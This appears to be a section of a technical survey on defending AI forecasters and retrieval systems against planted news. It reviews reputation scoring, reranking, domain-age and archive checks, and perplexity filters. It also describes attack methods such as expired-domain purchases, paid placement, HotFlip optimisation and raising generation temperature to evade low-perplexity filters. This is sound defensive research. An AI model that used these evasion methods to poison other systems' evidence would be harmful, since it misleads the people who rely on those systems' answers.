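Human raters cannot keep up with every new outlet. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, estimated reliability from the links between outlets. One of their methods scores an outlet by who links to it:

1. Collect news articles and record which outlets link to which. The weight w(a, b) is the share of outlet a's links that lead to outlet b.
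2. Give each outlet a starting value r: 1 if raters consider it reliable, −1 if they consider it unreliable, and 0 if its reliability is mixed or unknown.
3. Compute each outlet's score as ρ(b) = r(b) + γ Σ w(a, b) ρ(a), where the sum runs over all outlets a that link to b.
4. Repeat step 3 with the new scores until they stop changing. A positive score means reliable, and zero or below means unreliable.

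The factor γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far reputation spreads, and values below 0.5 worked best. Suppose an unrated outlet receives 10% of the links from an outlet with a score of 1 and 20% of the links from an outlet with a score of −1. With γ = 0.4, its score is 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.04, so the method classes it as unreliable.

Burdisso and colleagues built a graph of 17,057 outlets and 909,354 connections from the English-language part of a collection of 103 million news articles. They hid some of the known ratings and tried to recover them, measuring success with the F1 score, which combines the share of outlets assigned to a class that belong to it with the share of that class the method finds. The best method averaged 81 out of 100, with 97 for reliable outlets and 65 for unreliable ones. This test left out outlets with mixed reliability, and counting those as unreliable lowered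 the average to 76.

They also compared the estimates with NewsGuard's scores for 85 outlets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.80 when the method was given raters' judgments of whether those outlets were reliable. Without those judgments it was 0.67, which is a better guide to how well the method works for an unrated outlet.

If outlets were scored by the sites they link to, an attacker who knew this could easily raise a site's score by adding links. A site's owner controls its outgoing links but cannot make Reuters link back. This method was also much less accurate, with an average F1 of 62. The method that scored 81 gives some credit for outgoing links to well-regarded outlets. The version described above seems safer because it uses only incoming links. It scored 79, and the difference was not statistically significant.

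The graph also covers few of the unreliable sites that an attacker's site would resemble. It contained 67% of the outlets that raters had labelled reliable, but only 12% of those labelled unreliable. Because the starting values come mostly from MBFC, any bias in its ratings carries over to the estimates.

### Estimating reputation from agreement

An operator can also score sources by how often they agree with one another. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, call their method RA-RAG. It works as follows:

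1. Write a set of factual questions that the sources' documents should answer.
2. For each question, have a language model answer from one source's documents at a time. Replace any answer the documents don't support with "I don't know", and group answers that mean the same thing.
3. Give every source a weight of 1 and choose the answer to each question by weighted vote.
4. Compute each source's reliability p, the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring every "I don't know".
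5. Set its new weight to Np − 1, where N is the number of sources. Repeat the vote and the scoring until the weights settle.

When a user later asks a question, the system consults the most reliable sources with relevant information and takes a weighted vote. In one example, it asked six sources when a television series would return. Two with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, one with 0.89 gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote wrongly picks 2018, while the weighted vote picks 2017 by 4.34 to 1.48.

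In simulations with nine sources, some of them right only 10% of the time, RA-RAG stayed accurate as the number of these unreliable sources grew, while the accuracy of an unweighted vote fell sharply once there were more than four. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting only the four most reliable relevant ones reduced accuracy slightly, from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The method is weaker against an attacker who plans ahead. It starts by giving every site an equal vote, so a majority of sites that consistently repeat the same false answers would win the vote and then earn high weights. A single site could also report accurately for months and then publish one false story when it matters. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk from hacked accounts, which would keep their weights until someone updated them.

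They also tried the method on real claims, using Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts from an X account that covers breaking news. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 that came from fact-checkers' verdicts and manual checks. Judgements of individual claims were about 94% accurate for the politicians but only 80% for the X account, because few other sources had covered its recent posts. Forecasting questions often depend on recent, thinly covered news.

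### Ratings by language models

A language model can rate any site in seconds, including one no human has reviewed. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the homepage text of 2,302 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. All three models are now several generations old.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 33% of them. The models also matched MBFC on more than 90% of its high-credibility and low-credibility outlets, but they disagreed widely about the middle tier. GPT-4o mini called 75% of those outlets unreliable, and Gemini about half.

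All three models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. NewsGuard's ratings were the standard for reliability, so this slant is in addition to any in the ratings themselves.

The models' explanations for their ratings linked reliable outlets with neutral language, factual reporting and local news, and unreliable ones with sensationalism and conspiracy theories. An attacker can easily imitate the style of a reliable outlet. The planted articles in the forecasting studies read like ordinary news, so a homepage full of them would probably look respectable. The experiment didn't test this, because it used existing outlets rather than sites designed to fool a model.

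### Using a score to reorder articles

The simplest way to use scores is to set a hard cut-off, which reduces them to a domain list. NewsGuard used to show sites scoring below 60 in red and all others in green. Its *Note to Users* explains that NewsGuard now shows the number instead, because the colours hid differences within each group. A forecaster can use the full score to reorder articles before the model reads them.

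Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's relevance by a prior, a number that expresses how far to trust its source before reading it:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here sim(q, d) measures how closely document d matches query q, and λ(s) is the prior for source type s. The priors are set by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for machine-written text. The system retrieves 15 documents by relevance alone, reorders them and keeps five.

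For example, a forecaster that uses these priors might read three articles on whether a port will reopen this month. An attacker has planted a false report on a blog, and the only genuine local reporting comes from a newspaper that no service has rated. The relevance scores below are invented.

| Article | Relevance | Prior | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted blog post | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.460 | 1 | 3 |
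| Unrated local paper | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.308 | 2 | 4 |
| National newspaper | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 3 | 1 |
| Government notice | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 4 | 2 |

Reordering moves the planted post from first place to third, but the model still reads it and no longer reads the local report. The local paper would need a prior above 0.52 to overtake the post. If the attacker used an unrated domain instead of a blog, no default prior could help, because both articles would get the same prior and keep their original order.

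High relevance can also outweigh a poor reputation. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, planted articles averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance and genuine ones averaged 3.4. Under this formula, an average genuine article from an established news outlet would score 2.55. An average planted article would score 2.03 if it came from an unknown source, but 2.90 if it appeared on a blog.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on ten medical questions and 120 documents, ten of which were planted. The relevant share of the top five documents rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The small collection probably explains much of that improvement, since a source prior carries no information about a document's topic. The planted share fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose on two of the ten questions, even though every planted document was correctly labelled as machine-written or user-generated. They point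 out that an attacker who obtained a trusted label would avoid the penalty entirely.

### Reordering by who controls the page

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested a cruder measure of reputation on a larger scale. They studied models that recommend products after reading ten web pages, and replaced a real brand with an invented one in the top three pages. They then reordered the pages by who can publish on them, putting licensed media and brands' own pages first, shops and marketplaces next, and user-generated pages last. They kept the search order within each group.

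The reordering cut the share of answers that recommended the invented brand from 50.4% to 42.1% across six open models and 225 products. It prevented about 17% of the false recommendations, lowered the rate for every model and removed no legitimate recommendations. Telling models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands raised the rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points in a test on all 12 models in the study.

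The effect was limited partly because the altered pages stayed in the evidence, where three of them can reinforce one another even after they move. Order does matter, since a single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it came first but had almost no effect lower down.

The test may also understate how well the method works against an outsider. User-generated pages made up 52% of first-ranked results but only about a third of the top three overall, so roughly two-thirds of the altered pages were on media, company or shopping sites. An ordinary member of the public could not have written those pages, and reordering would often leave them near the top.

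### Showing the model a credibility label

Instead of reordering the articles, an operator can label each one and leave the weighing to the model. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, called this credibility-aware generation. The model receives the question x and a set of pairs (c, d), where d is a document and c is its label: high, medium or low. They compute the label as

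c = min(max(R − ⌊T/t⌋, 1), S)

R is the relevance level, T is the document's age when the user asks the question, t is a time threshold, and S is the source's reliability level. The brackets mean rounding down. One advantage of taking the minimum instead of multiplying is that a highly relevant article from an unreliable source still gets a low label.

Pan and colleagues found that most models of the time made poor use of such labels, so they trained models on about 15,000 labelled examples with explanations that referred to the labels. They tested the trained models on 480 multiple-choice news questions for which half to three-quarters of the articles were fake. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25. Mistral-7B scored 0.20 without labels, 0.32 with labels and 0.61 after training. Labels without training had mixed effects on other models, raising ChatGPT's score from 0.23 to 0.41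 but lowering LLaMA-2-70B's from 0.43 to 0.28.

The fake articles in this test always had low source reliability, so the test measured whether models follow correct labels. Some models may no longer need training to do this, since GPT-6 Sol followed the track records in its prompt every time in the experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu. Assigning the right label to an article from an unfamiliar site is harder.

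### An outlet's score and a single article

All these methods score whole outlets, but a single planted article can be enough to deceive the forecaster. Microsoft, which has offered NewsGuard's ratings in its browser, warns users that the ratings apply to entire sites and not to each article. The Seattle Times, for example, has a perfect score, but like most newspapers it also publishes opinion pieces. When Reuters briefly repeated the false Walmart announcement of 2021, the story would have carried Reuters' high score.

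A low reputation score can also exclude useful evidence. A state newspaper may be unreliable on its government's record but the best source for what the government has just announced. For a question about whether a ministry will publish a new tariff schedule, a filter that rejects the newspaper could remove the announcement that settles the answer. An operator could reduce this problem by scoring an outlet separately for different kinds of claim, though neither NewsGuard nor MBFC divides its main score that way.

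### Choosing a default for unrated outlets

Every scoring system needs a rule for outlets it doesn't cover, and that rule can matter more than the scores. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources 0.35, so an unrated local newspaper ranks below a forum post, which gets 0.40. Burdisso and colleagues suggest giving outlets missing from their graph a score of 0, which they describe as undetermined, but their own classification rule treats 0 as unreliable.

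Combining ratings reduces the number of unrated outlets. The University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility uses NewsGuard's rating where one exists and MBFC's where it doesn't. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, merges many experts' lists into one consensus score. These methods help with established outlets that one rater has missed, but a site that an attacker set up last week won't be on any list.

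A low default score for unrated outlets stops most new attack sites but also suppresses genuine local reporting, while a high default admits both. An operator needs other evidence, such as how long each outlet has been publishing, to tell an unrated newspaper from a site created for an attack.

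## Checks of publication history

Even a small local newspaper usually has years of published articles, which a site created for an attack lacks. Checks of an outlet's publication history are only as reliable as the records they use, and attackers can write some of those records themselves.

### Records of an outlet's past

The registries that run domain endings such as .com record when each domain was registered. Anyone can look up the date through WHOIS or its successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol. The lookup sometimes fails, so an operator needs a rule for domains without a date. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) compiled a dataset of 2,672 domains, nearly all with known credibility problems, and got a registration date for 87% of them.

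The registration date shows when someone claimed the domain name, which may be years before the site published any news. Web archives such as the Wayback Machine store dated copies of pages, so the earliest copy shows that the site was running by then. Public logs of sites' HTTPS certificates provide another independent date. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) used such records to reconstruct the technical details of 368 of the 575 offline disinformation sites in its collection.

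Archived copies also show how much an outlet published and on what subjects. A site that covered gardening until March and has covered only lithium mining since April warrants further checks.

| Record | Who keeps it | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration date | Registry | Buy an older domain |
| Earliest archived page or certificate | Archive or certificate log | Buy an older domain, or set up a site and wait |
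| Past volume and subjects | Publisher, and any crawler that made copies | Rewrite the site's own archive, but not the copies |
| Author's earlier work | Publisher, and other sites that ran the byline | Invent a writer or use a real one's name |
| Article's stated date | Publisher | Write any date |
| Date a crawler first saw the article | Crawler | Publish early, but not backdate |

Author records are among the easiest to fake. 404 Media's *A beloved tech blog TUAW is now publishing AI articles* describes how the new owners of an old technology site published apparently machine-written stories under the names of its former journalists, with AI-generated photos. They also ran the old articles through a summarisation tool and republished the results under the wrong bylines. Anyone who checked only the site would have found the names of dozens of real journalists and a long archive.

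Writers who may not exist also appear on otherwise genuine sites. Waugh (2026), in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, raised questions about four other prolific cryptocurrency writers. A name can have a long list of articles even if no such person exists.

### Why stated dates are weak evidence

Crawlers collected the articles in Lu and Zhang's news archive between June 2024 and September 2025, but the articles' stated dates ran from 1995 to 2029. Lu and Zhang therefore ignored the stated dates and used the crawl time. Their forecasters could retrieve only articles crawled in the 60 days before the forecast date.

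A crawl date proves that a page existed by then, but the page may be older. If an article is dated six months ago and a crawler that visits the site daily first recorded it yesterday, the stated date is probably false. The same gap is weak evidence of a false date if the crawler visits only twice a year.

Comparing the two dates catches only backdating, so it misses planted articles that carry their true date. The planted articles in Lu and Zhang's study carried dates from 1 to 20 days before the forecast. Since no crawler had collected these articles, the study couldn't test this check.

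Search engines' date filters are unreliable too. Researchers who test forecasters on past questions often use these filters to hide later news. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues audited the filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), using 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they retrieved about 100 pages that the search engine dated before the question opened. A language model then rated how much later information each page revealed.

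| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The rates per question are high partly because one bad page out of 100 is enough for a question to be counted. The model's ratings exactly matched human ratings on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

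El Lahib and colleagues identify four causes:

- **Updated pages.** For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- **Related-content boxes.** An article from 2016 contained nothing new itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong metadata.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
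- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that none had happened.

Leaks of this kind don't endanger a live forecaster, because the events it predicts haven't happened yet. But the first three faults still matter for screening, because they mean that an old page can contain new text. Someone who can edit an established page can add a false paragraph that looks as old as the page. A box of related stories can include a headline from an outlet that the operator would have rejected.

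An operator can reduce the problem by extracting only the main text, comparing it with the last archived copy, and dating each new sentence to when a crawler first retrieved it. Honest publishers often update their pages, so the operator shouldn't remove a page just because it changed.

### Predicting credibility from a site's record

Domain age is a common signal in fraud detection. *LOKI* (2025), for example, describes a scam-site detector whose inputs include a domain's age and the time until its registration expires. Researchers have had less success using domain age to assess news.

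Hounsel and colleagues trained a classifier on about 550 each of disinformation, news and other sites, using 33 features of their domains, certificates and hosting. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 for disinformation. The most useful feature was whether the domain name contained a word such as "herald" or "tribune". Time since registration ranked only 21st, although overlapping features, such as time to expiry, may have reduced its measured importance.

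The classifier did much worse on live data. It processed 1.3 million websites in five days, and of 100 sampled sites that it labelled as disinformation, only 5 were. Hounsel and colleagues considered this good enough for a system in which people review the alarms, but if a forecaster removed every flagged site, about 19 in 20 of the removals would be mistakes. Part of the drop occurred because disinformation sites are rare among all websites. The training data may also have contributed, since only about a third of its disinformation sites were still online, compared with all of its news sites.

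Many unreliable sites are also old. The median age in the CRED-1 dataset is 14 years, and Loth and colleagues conclude that age is not a strong signal of misinformation. That is true of the sites they studied, but the dataset probably misses very new sites because reviewers need time to notice a site and add it to a list. The youngest domain with a known date was almost a year old. An age rule would admit most of the sites in the dataset but could still block one that an attacker registered last week.

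A site's articles can provide better evidence than its registration. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a method that rates an outlet without knowing its name. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks each article against Google search results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. Each article then gets the weight

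w = 1 / (Y − y + 1)

where y is the year of the article and Y is the year of the outlet's newest article. The method calculates the weighted share of articles in each category, such as factual or misleading. A decision tree uses these shares to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check gives the outlet low, medium or high credibility.

On a set of about 300 outlets, the method was right 88% of the time with the weights and 83% without them. The more relevant test used 60 outlets whose articles all appeared after Llama's release, including 30 new outlets. The method rated 55 of the 60 correctly (92%), while GPT-5.5 rated 56% correctly from its own knowledge. With so few outlets, the method's true accuracy could plausibly be between 82% and 96%. All five errors were off by one level.

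Most of the errors in both tests came from outlets with few articles. One site had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. The 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it made up 71% of the total weight (1 ÷ 1.4). The model misjudged that article, which raised the site's rating from medium to high. Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low, was rated high because the dataset contained a single accurate article from it. Every misclassified outlet in the batch of errors that Eldifrawi and colleagues examined had fewer than eight articles.

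Requiring more than eight articles, as they recommend, would help with honest mistakes but would hardly slow an attacker, because a language model can fill a new site with accurate rewrites of real news in minutes. If 49 articles from this year are accurate and one is false, the false one counts for 2% of the total. Articles from the same calendar year also get equal weight, so a site that changed hands in September would keep full credit for what its former owners published from January to August.

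### A minimum age and an invented concept

The simplest check of publication history is a minimum age. Its effect depends on whether the operator applies it to the domain, the account or the article, as an experiment on AI search tools shows. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that was not yet on the web and posted articles about it on nine established platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI search tools had cited the posts. The fastest, ByteDance's Doubao, did so within a day.

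A minimum domain age would have stopped none of this, because the platforms are all many years old. It would have blocked a site that the researchers hosted themselves, but the search tools did not use that site anyway. In a separate comparison, none of 40 posts on it was cited within a week. That was only one site, and some search tools do use others with no known reputation. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's responses drew on sites of unknown origin that posed as local news outlets, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

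A minimum account age would probably have stopped the researchers, who registered their own accounts, but not a commercial service. For $14, Liu and colleagues hired a vendor to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Doubao cited one of the posts within an hour of the last one.

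Holding every new article for seven days would have prevented all the citations in the first week, but it would only have delayed the later ones, because the tools were still citing the posts when the researchers deleted them after day 11. Doubao kept citing the deleted posts for the remaining four days of the experiment. A forecaster that stores articles could have the same problem, so its operator should check that a held article is still online before releasing it.

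The invented concept was an easy case because no other pages competed with the posts. When Liu and colleagues posted about a widely discussed topic, only three of the ten tools cited their posts. The researchers also measured citations, not forecasts.

### Old domains under new owners

An attacker can also get past an age rule by buying an old domain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in ten collections of images used to train AI models. The collections list web addresses, and some were on domains whose owners had stopped paying for them. A buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each collection for $60 a year or less. The domains the researchers bought received about 15 million requests a month and never served harmful content.

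The same thing happens to newspapers. The Ashland Daily Tidings in Oregon closed in 2023, and AI-generated content has since taken over its website, according to *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon* (Chávez and Haas, 2025). It also happens to domains with no past in news. The former address of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, is now an AI content farm, according to *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

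The registration date reveals some of these takeovers. The registry records a new date when a domain lapses completely and someone registers it again, but keeps the old date if the owner sells the domain before it lapses. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that buys working news sites and fills them with AI-written articles under fake writers' names. The registration date can stay the same after such a sale.

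Archived pages can reveal a takeover that the domain's registration date doesn't show. Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* used them to confirm that news-reporter.com had once belonged to a newspaper in Georgia. An operator could automate this check by looking for a long gap in publication followed by new subjects, new writers or much higher output, and then count the outlet's age from when publication resumed. The check would miss a takeover if the buyer continued the old coverage.

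It would also raise false alarms. Carlini and colleagues searched one image collection for domains that had apparently changed hands and whose images had changed, and found three. One belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The other two still had their original owners, who had let a record lapse and re-encoded their images.

### Waiting and renting

An attacker who plans ahead can register a domain and wait until it is old enough to pass the check. Hounsel and colleagues argue that the need to plan ahead deters attackers, and it does stop someone who reacts to a question that opened yesterday. It is a weaker obstacle when the question concerns an election or another event whose date is known years in advance. An attacker can also use one aged site for many questions, which reduces the preparation needed for each.

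Some established sites sell sponsored articles, so a buyer can publish there without waiting for a new site to build a history. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired already had accounts with a history. An outlet's age is no evidence about an article that an outsider paid to place there, so an operator would have to identify sponsored and contributed pages separately.

### What a minimum age costs

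Holding back new articles hurts forecasts because the most useful report may be only hours old. A 24-hour delay makes little difference to a question that settles in three months, but it can exclude the decisive evidence for one that settles tomorrow. Setting a minimum age for outlets instead of articles avoids this problem, since established publishers' stories still get through immediately.

Favouring older domains penalises new outlets, some of which are honest. In Ashland, for example, the editor of Ashland.news used to work for the Daily Tidings. A rule based on domain age alone would favour the old newspaper's address, with its AI-generated content, over Ashland.news. Hounsel and colleagues' classifier might also penalise Ashland.news, because disinformation sites in their data were more likely to use newer domain endings such as .news.

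A more lenient rule would require an unrated outlet to have archived news articles from before the forecasting question opened. This would exclude sites created in response to the question while admitting an honest outlet that is only a few months old. It would still wrongly reject newspapers launched after the question opened and small outlets that no archive has copied. Giving less weight to articles from these outlets, and from domains whose registration lookup fails, is safer than discarding them.

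## Perplexity filters

A planted article can appear on a permitted domain with a long history and a good reputation, so some filters ignore the source and examine the wording. The simplest of these measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text.

### How the score works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the standard formula:

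PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here t is the number of tokens scored, and p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model reads "The central bank cut rates" and gives these invented probabilities to the four tokens after "The":

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| central | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| bank | 0.8 | 0.223 |
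| cut | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| rates | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The last column averages 1.207, so the perplexity is exp(1.207), or 3.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if there were 3.3 equally likely tokens. If the sentence ended in "ribbons", with a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity would be 18.8. One odd word matters much less in a full article, because the same change would raise the perplexity of a 500-token text by only about 1.4%.

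### Two opposite tests

A high-side filter removes texts whose perplexity is above a threshold. It targets attacks that optimize a passage so that the retriever selects it. One such method, HotFlip, repeatedly swaps tokens to bring the passage closer to the target question in the retriever's numerical representation of meaning. This often produces a string of unrelated words, which has very high perplexity.

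A low-side filter removes texts whose perplexity is below a threshold. It targets fluent text written by a language model, which mostly picks tokens it considers likely, while human writers make less predictable choices. This filter matters more for forecasters, because an attacker who can only publish articles can't optimise them against the retriever.

An operator can set either threshold using only genuine articles. For a low-side filter that rejects 5% of genuine news, the operator scores a sample of genuine articles and sets the threshold at the 5th percentile, which is roughly the 100th-lowest score in a sample of 2,000. A high-side filter uses the 95th percentile. To apply both filters and still reject 5% in total, the operator can reject the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

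This procedure sets the false-positive rate but not the miss rate, which depends on how the attacker writes. The 5% rate also applies only to articles that resemble the sample. For example, articles from before 2020 are almost certainly human-written, but the scoring model may have seen them in training, which would give them lower perplexity than today's news.

### The test on a forecaster

Lu and Zhang tested a filter that removes articles with low perplexity on the weaker of their two Qwen forecasters, using five planted articles per question that favoured a yes answer. They scored the articles with Qwen2.5-7B, which had also generated the planted ones. Genuine news had a median perplexity of 8.9, compared with 2.9 for planted articles. A false report that Tether had filed for bankruptcy scored 2.7.

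With the threshold set to remove 5% of genuine news, the filter removed every planted article. It removed 92% of them when a different model scored the articles.

Lu and Zhang then changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. They raised it from 0.8 to 1.2 when generating the planted articles, with these results:

| | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.2 |
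|---|---|---|
| Median perplexity of planted articles | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Planted articles removed | 100% | 31% |
| Average shift without the filter | +0.215 | +0.211 |
| Average shift with the filter | about 0 | +0.174 |
| Reversal rate without the filter | 74% | 75% |
| Reversal rate with the filter | no planted articles left | 67% |

The more random articles were just as persuasive, so changing the setting did not weaken the attack. The result after filtering is also roughly what one would expect from the number of articles that survived. The filter let through 69% of them, or about 3.5 per question. In the main experiment, three planted articles with no filter reversed 70% of forecasts. If the filter caught each article independently, it would remove all five on only about 0.3% of questions. Adding articles on the topic explains little of the remaining shift, since five balanced placebo articles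 raised forecasts by only 0.036.

A higher threshold would catch more of these articles but also discard more genuine news. The filter removed fewer than half of the more random articles, so its threshold must have been below their median of 5.8. Raising it to 5.8 would catch half of them but discard more than 5% and less than half of genuine news. Lu and Zhang don't give the exact share.

They also don't report the forecaster's accuracy on clean news with the filter running. All the planted articles came from one small model, so the experiment provides little evidence about text from today's best models.

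### Results from question answering

Other evidence comes from retrieval systems that answer factual questions. Researchers in this area have mostly tested high-side filters, which have mostly failed.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of perplexity filters. Each planted passage consisted of the target question followed by text that GPT-4 had written to support a false answer. The planted and genuine passages had similar perplexities, so a filter that caught most of the planted ones also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. Zou and colleagues suggest that the perplexities were similar because both parts of a planted passage are ordinary language. They also tested passages in which text optimised against the retriever replaced the question, and these were only slightly easier to detect.

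*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a type of system that turns its documents into a network of entities and relations. The planted text inserted false relations, such as the wrong attack technique for a well-known piece of malware. A filter that flags high-perplexity text had an AUROC of 0.53 for planted text written by GPT-4o, barely better than chance. The AUROC was 0.68 for text from a Llama model, but catching 80% of that text meant flagging 60% of the clean text.

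*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that degrade a system's answers without making it refuse. On general-knowledge questions, perplexity barely separated planted passages from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.548, where 0.5 is chance. Planted passages had an average perplexity of 12.2 and clean ones 29.0, but a few extreme values raised the clean average (the standard deviation was 101.1), and nearly half of the clean passages scored below a typical planted one.

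On financial questions, the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, and a filter that rejects high-perplexity text missed all of them. According to the paper, a filter that rejects low-perplexity text would penalise the most reliable genuine passages.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering 13 attacks. On a standard set of questions drawn from Google searches, a filter that flags high-perplexity text did not reduce any attack's success rate by more than 2 percentage points. The threshold may have been too lenient, because the filter flagged no genuine text there.

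Results for one of the attacks, AgentPoison, support this explanation. The filter missed all of the AgentPoison passages on the Google questions but caught all of them on another set, where it also flagged 7% of genuine text. However, some of the benchmark's figures contradict one another. For a different attack, the benchmark lists no false positives and no misses, but only 46% of passages as correctly classified.

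In *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared garbled and readable attacks. They altered irrelevant documents so that a search would return them, then measured average perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The ranges below cover four retrievers.

| Text | General questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents | 143 | 143 |
| Optimised string in one place | 113 to 5,726 | 86 to 466 |
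| Optimised tokens spread through the document | 392 to 12,021 | 252 to 1,095 |
| Target question added | 119 | 100 |
| Document reworded by a trained model | 74 | 53 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that perplexity detects optimised strings but not readable attacks. Their figures mostly support this, although optimised strings inserted in one place had lower perplexity than the average for genuine text in three of eight cases. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), readable text also passed a filter that rejects high-perplexity text, because the planted text kept a fluent clinical style.

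### Why the results differ

The low-side filter in the forecasting test caught everything at first, while the high-side filters in question answering caught little, partly because the two kinds of filter flag opposite ends of the perplexity range. A high-side filter would have missed nearly all of Lu and Zhang's original articles, which scored well below genuine news. A low-side filter might have caught some of the readable documents in the table above, which scored below the genuine average.

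Reversing the test doesn't help when the scores overlap almost completely. Liang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.53 for GPT-4o text, and reversing the test would change it to 0.47.

Liang and colleagues expected machine-written text to have higher perplexity than human writing, but Lu and Zhang found the opposite. Both patterns are possible because perplexity depends on a text's content as well as its style. A statement that contradicts well-known facts can raise perplexity even in fluent prose. An invented news event may raise it less, because the scoring model's training data doesn't cover that week's events.

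The choice of scoring model also matters, because text is usually most predictable to the model that wrote it. Lu and Zhang's main test used the same model to write and score the text. The drop from 100% to 92% with another scorer suggests that this gave the filter a modest advantage in their case, but a real operator wouldn't know which model the attacker had used.

Two of the question-answering studies don't name the language model that produced their perplexity scores. Zou and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both say they calculated perplexity with cl100k_base from OpenAI's tiktoken software. That is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign them probabilities, so it can't have produced the scores on its own.

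Normal perplexity also varies with subject matter. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives typical GPT-2 perplexities of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation. A filter that rejects text scoring above 45 would therefore admit typical web pages but reject typical technical manuals. The benchmark's researchers attribute the filter's failure to this kind of variety, since their collections combined texts from many sources.

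News is probably more uniform, which would have helped Lu and Zhang's filter. But some genuine news, such as earnings reports and match results, follows a template. A filter that removes low-perplexity text would probably remove more than 5% of these articles even if it removed 5% of all news. An operator could set a separate threshold for each type of story, or use a detector that compares two models' scores to correct for predictable subject matter.

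Perplexity is less reliable for short passages because it averages over fewer tokens. Suppose a writer's style has a true perplexity of 8, and the tokens' −log p values are independent with a standard deviation of 2. About 95% of 40-token passages in that style would score between 4.3 and 14.9. For 600-token articles, the range would be 6.8 to 9.4. Lu and Zhang's articles had 350 to 500 words, while the passages in PoisonedRAG were much shorter, so the forecasting test was easier in this respect.

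Length may also partly explain why genuine documents had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 143 in the tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, far above Thornton's typical range for web text. The opening tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model has little context, and they make up a larger share of a short passage. Whatever the cause, an operator can't copy a threshold from a published study and has to set one using the filter's own model and texts similar in subject and length to those the forecaster will retrieve.

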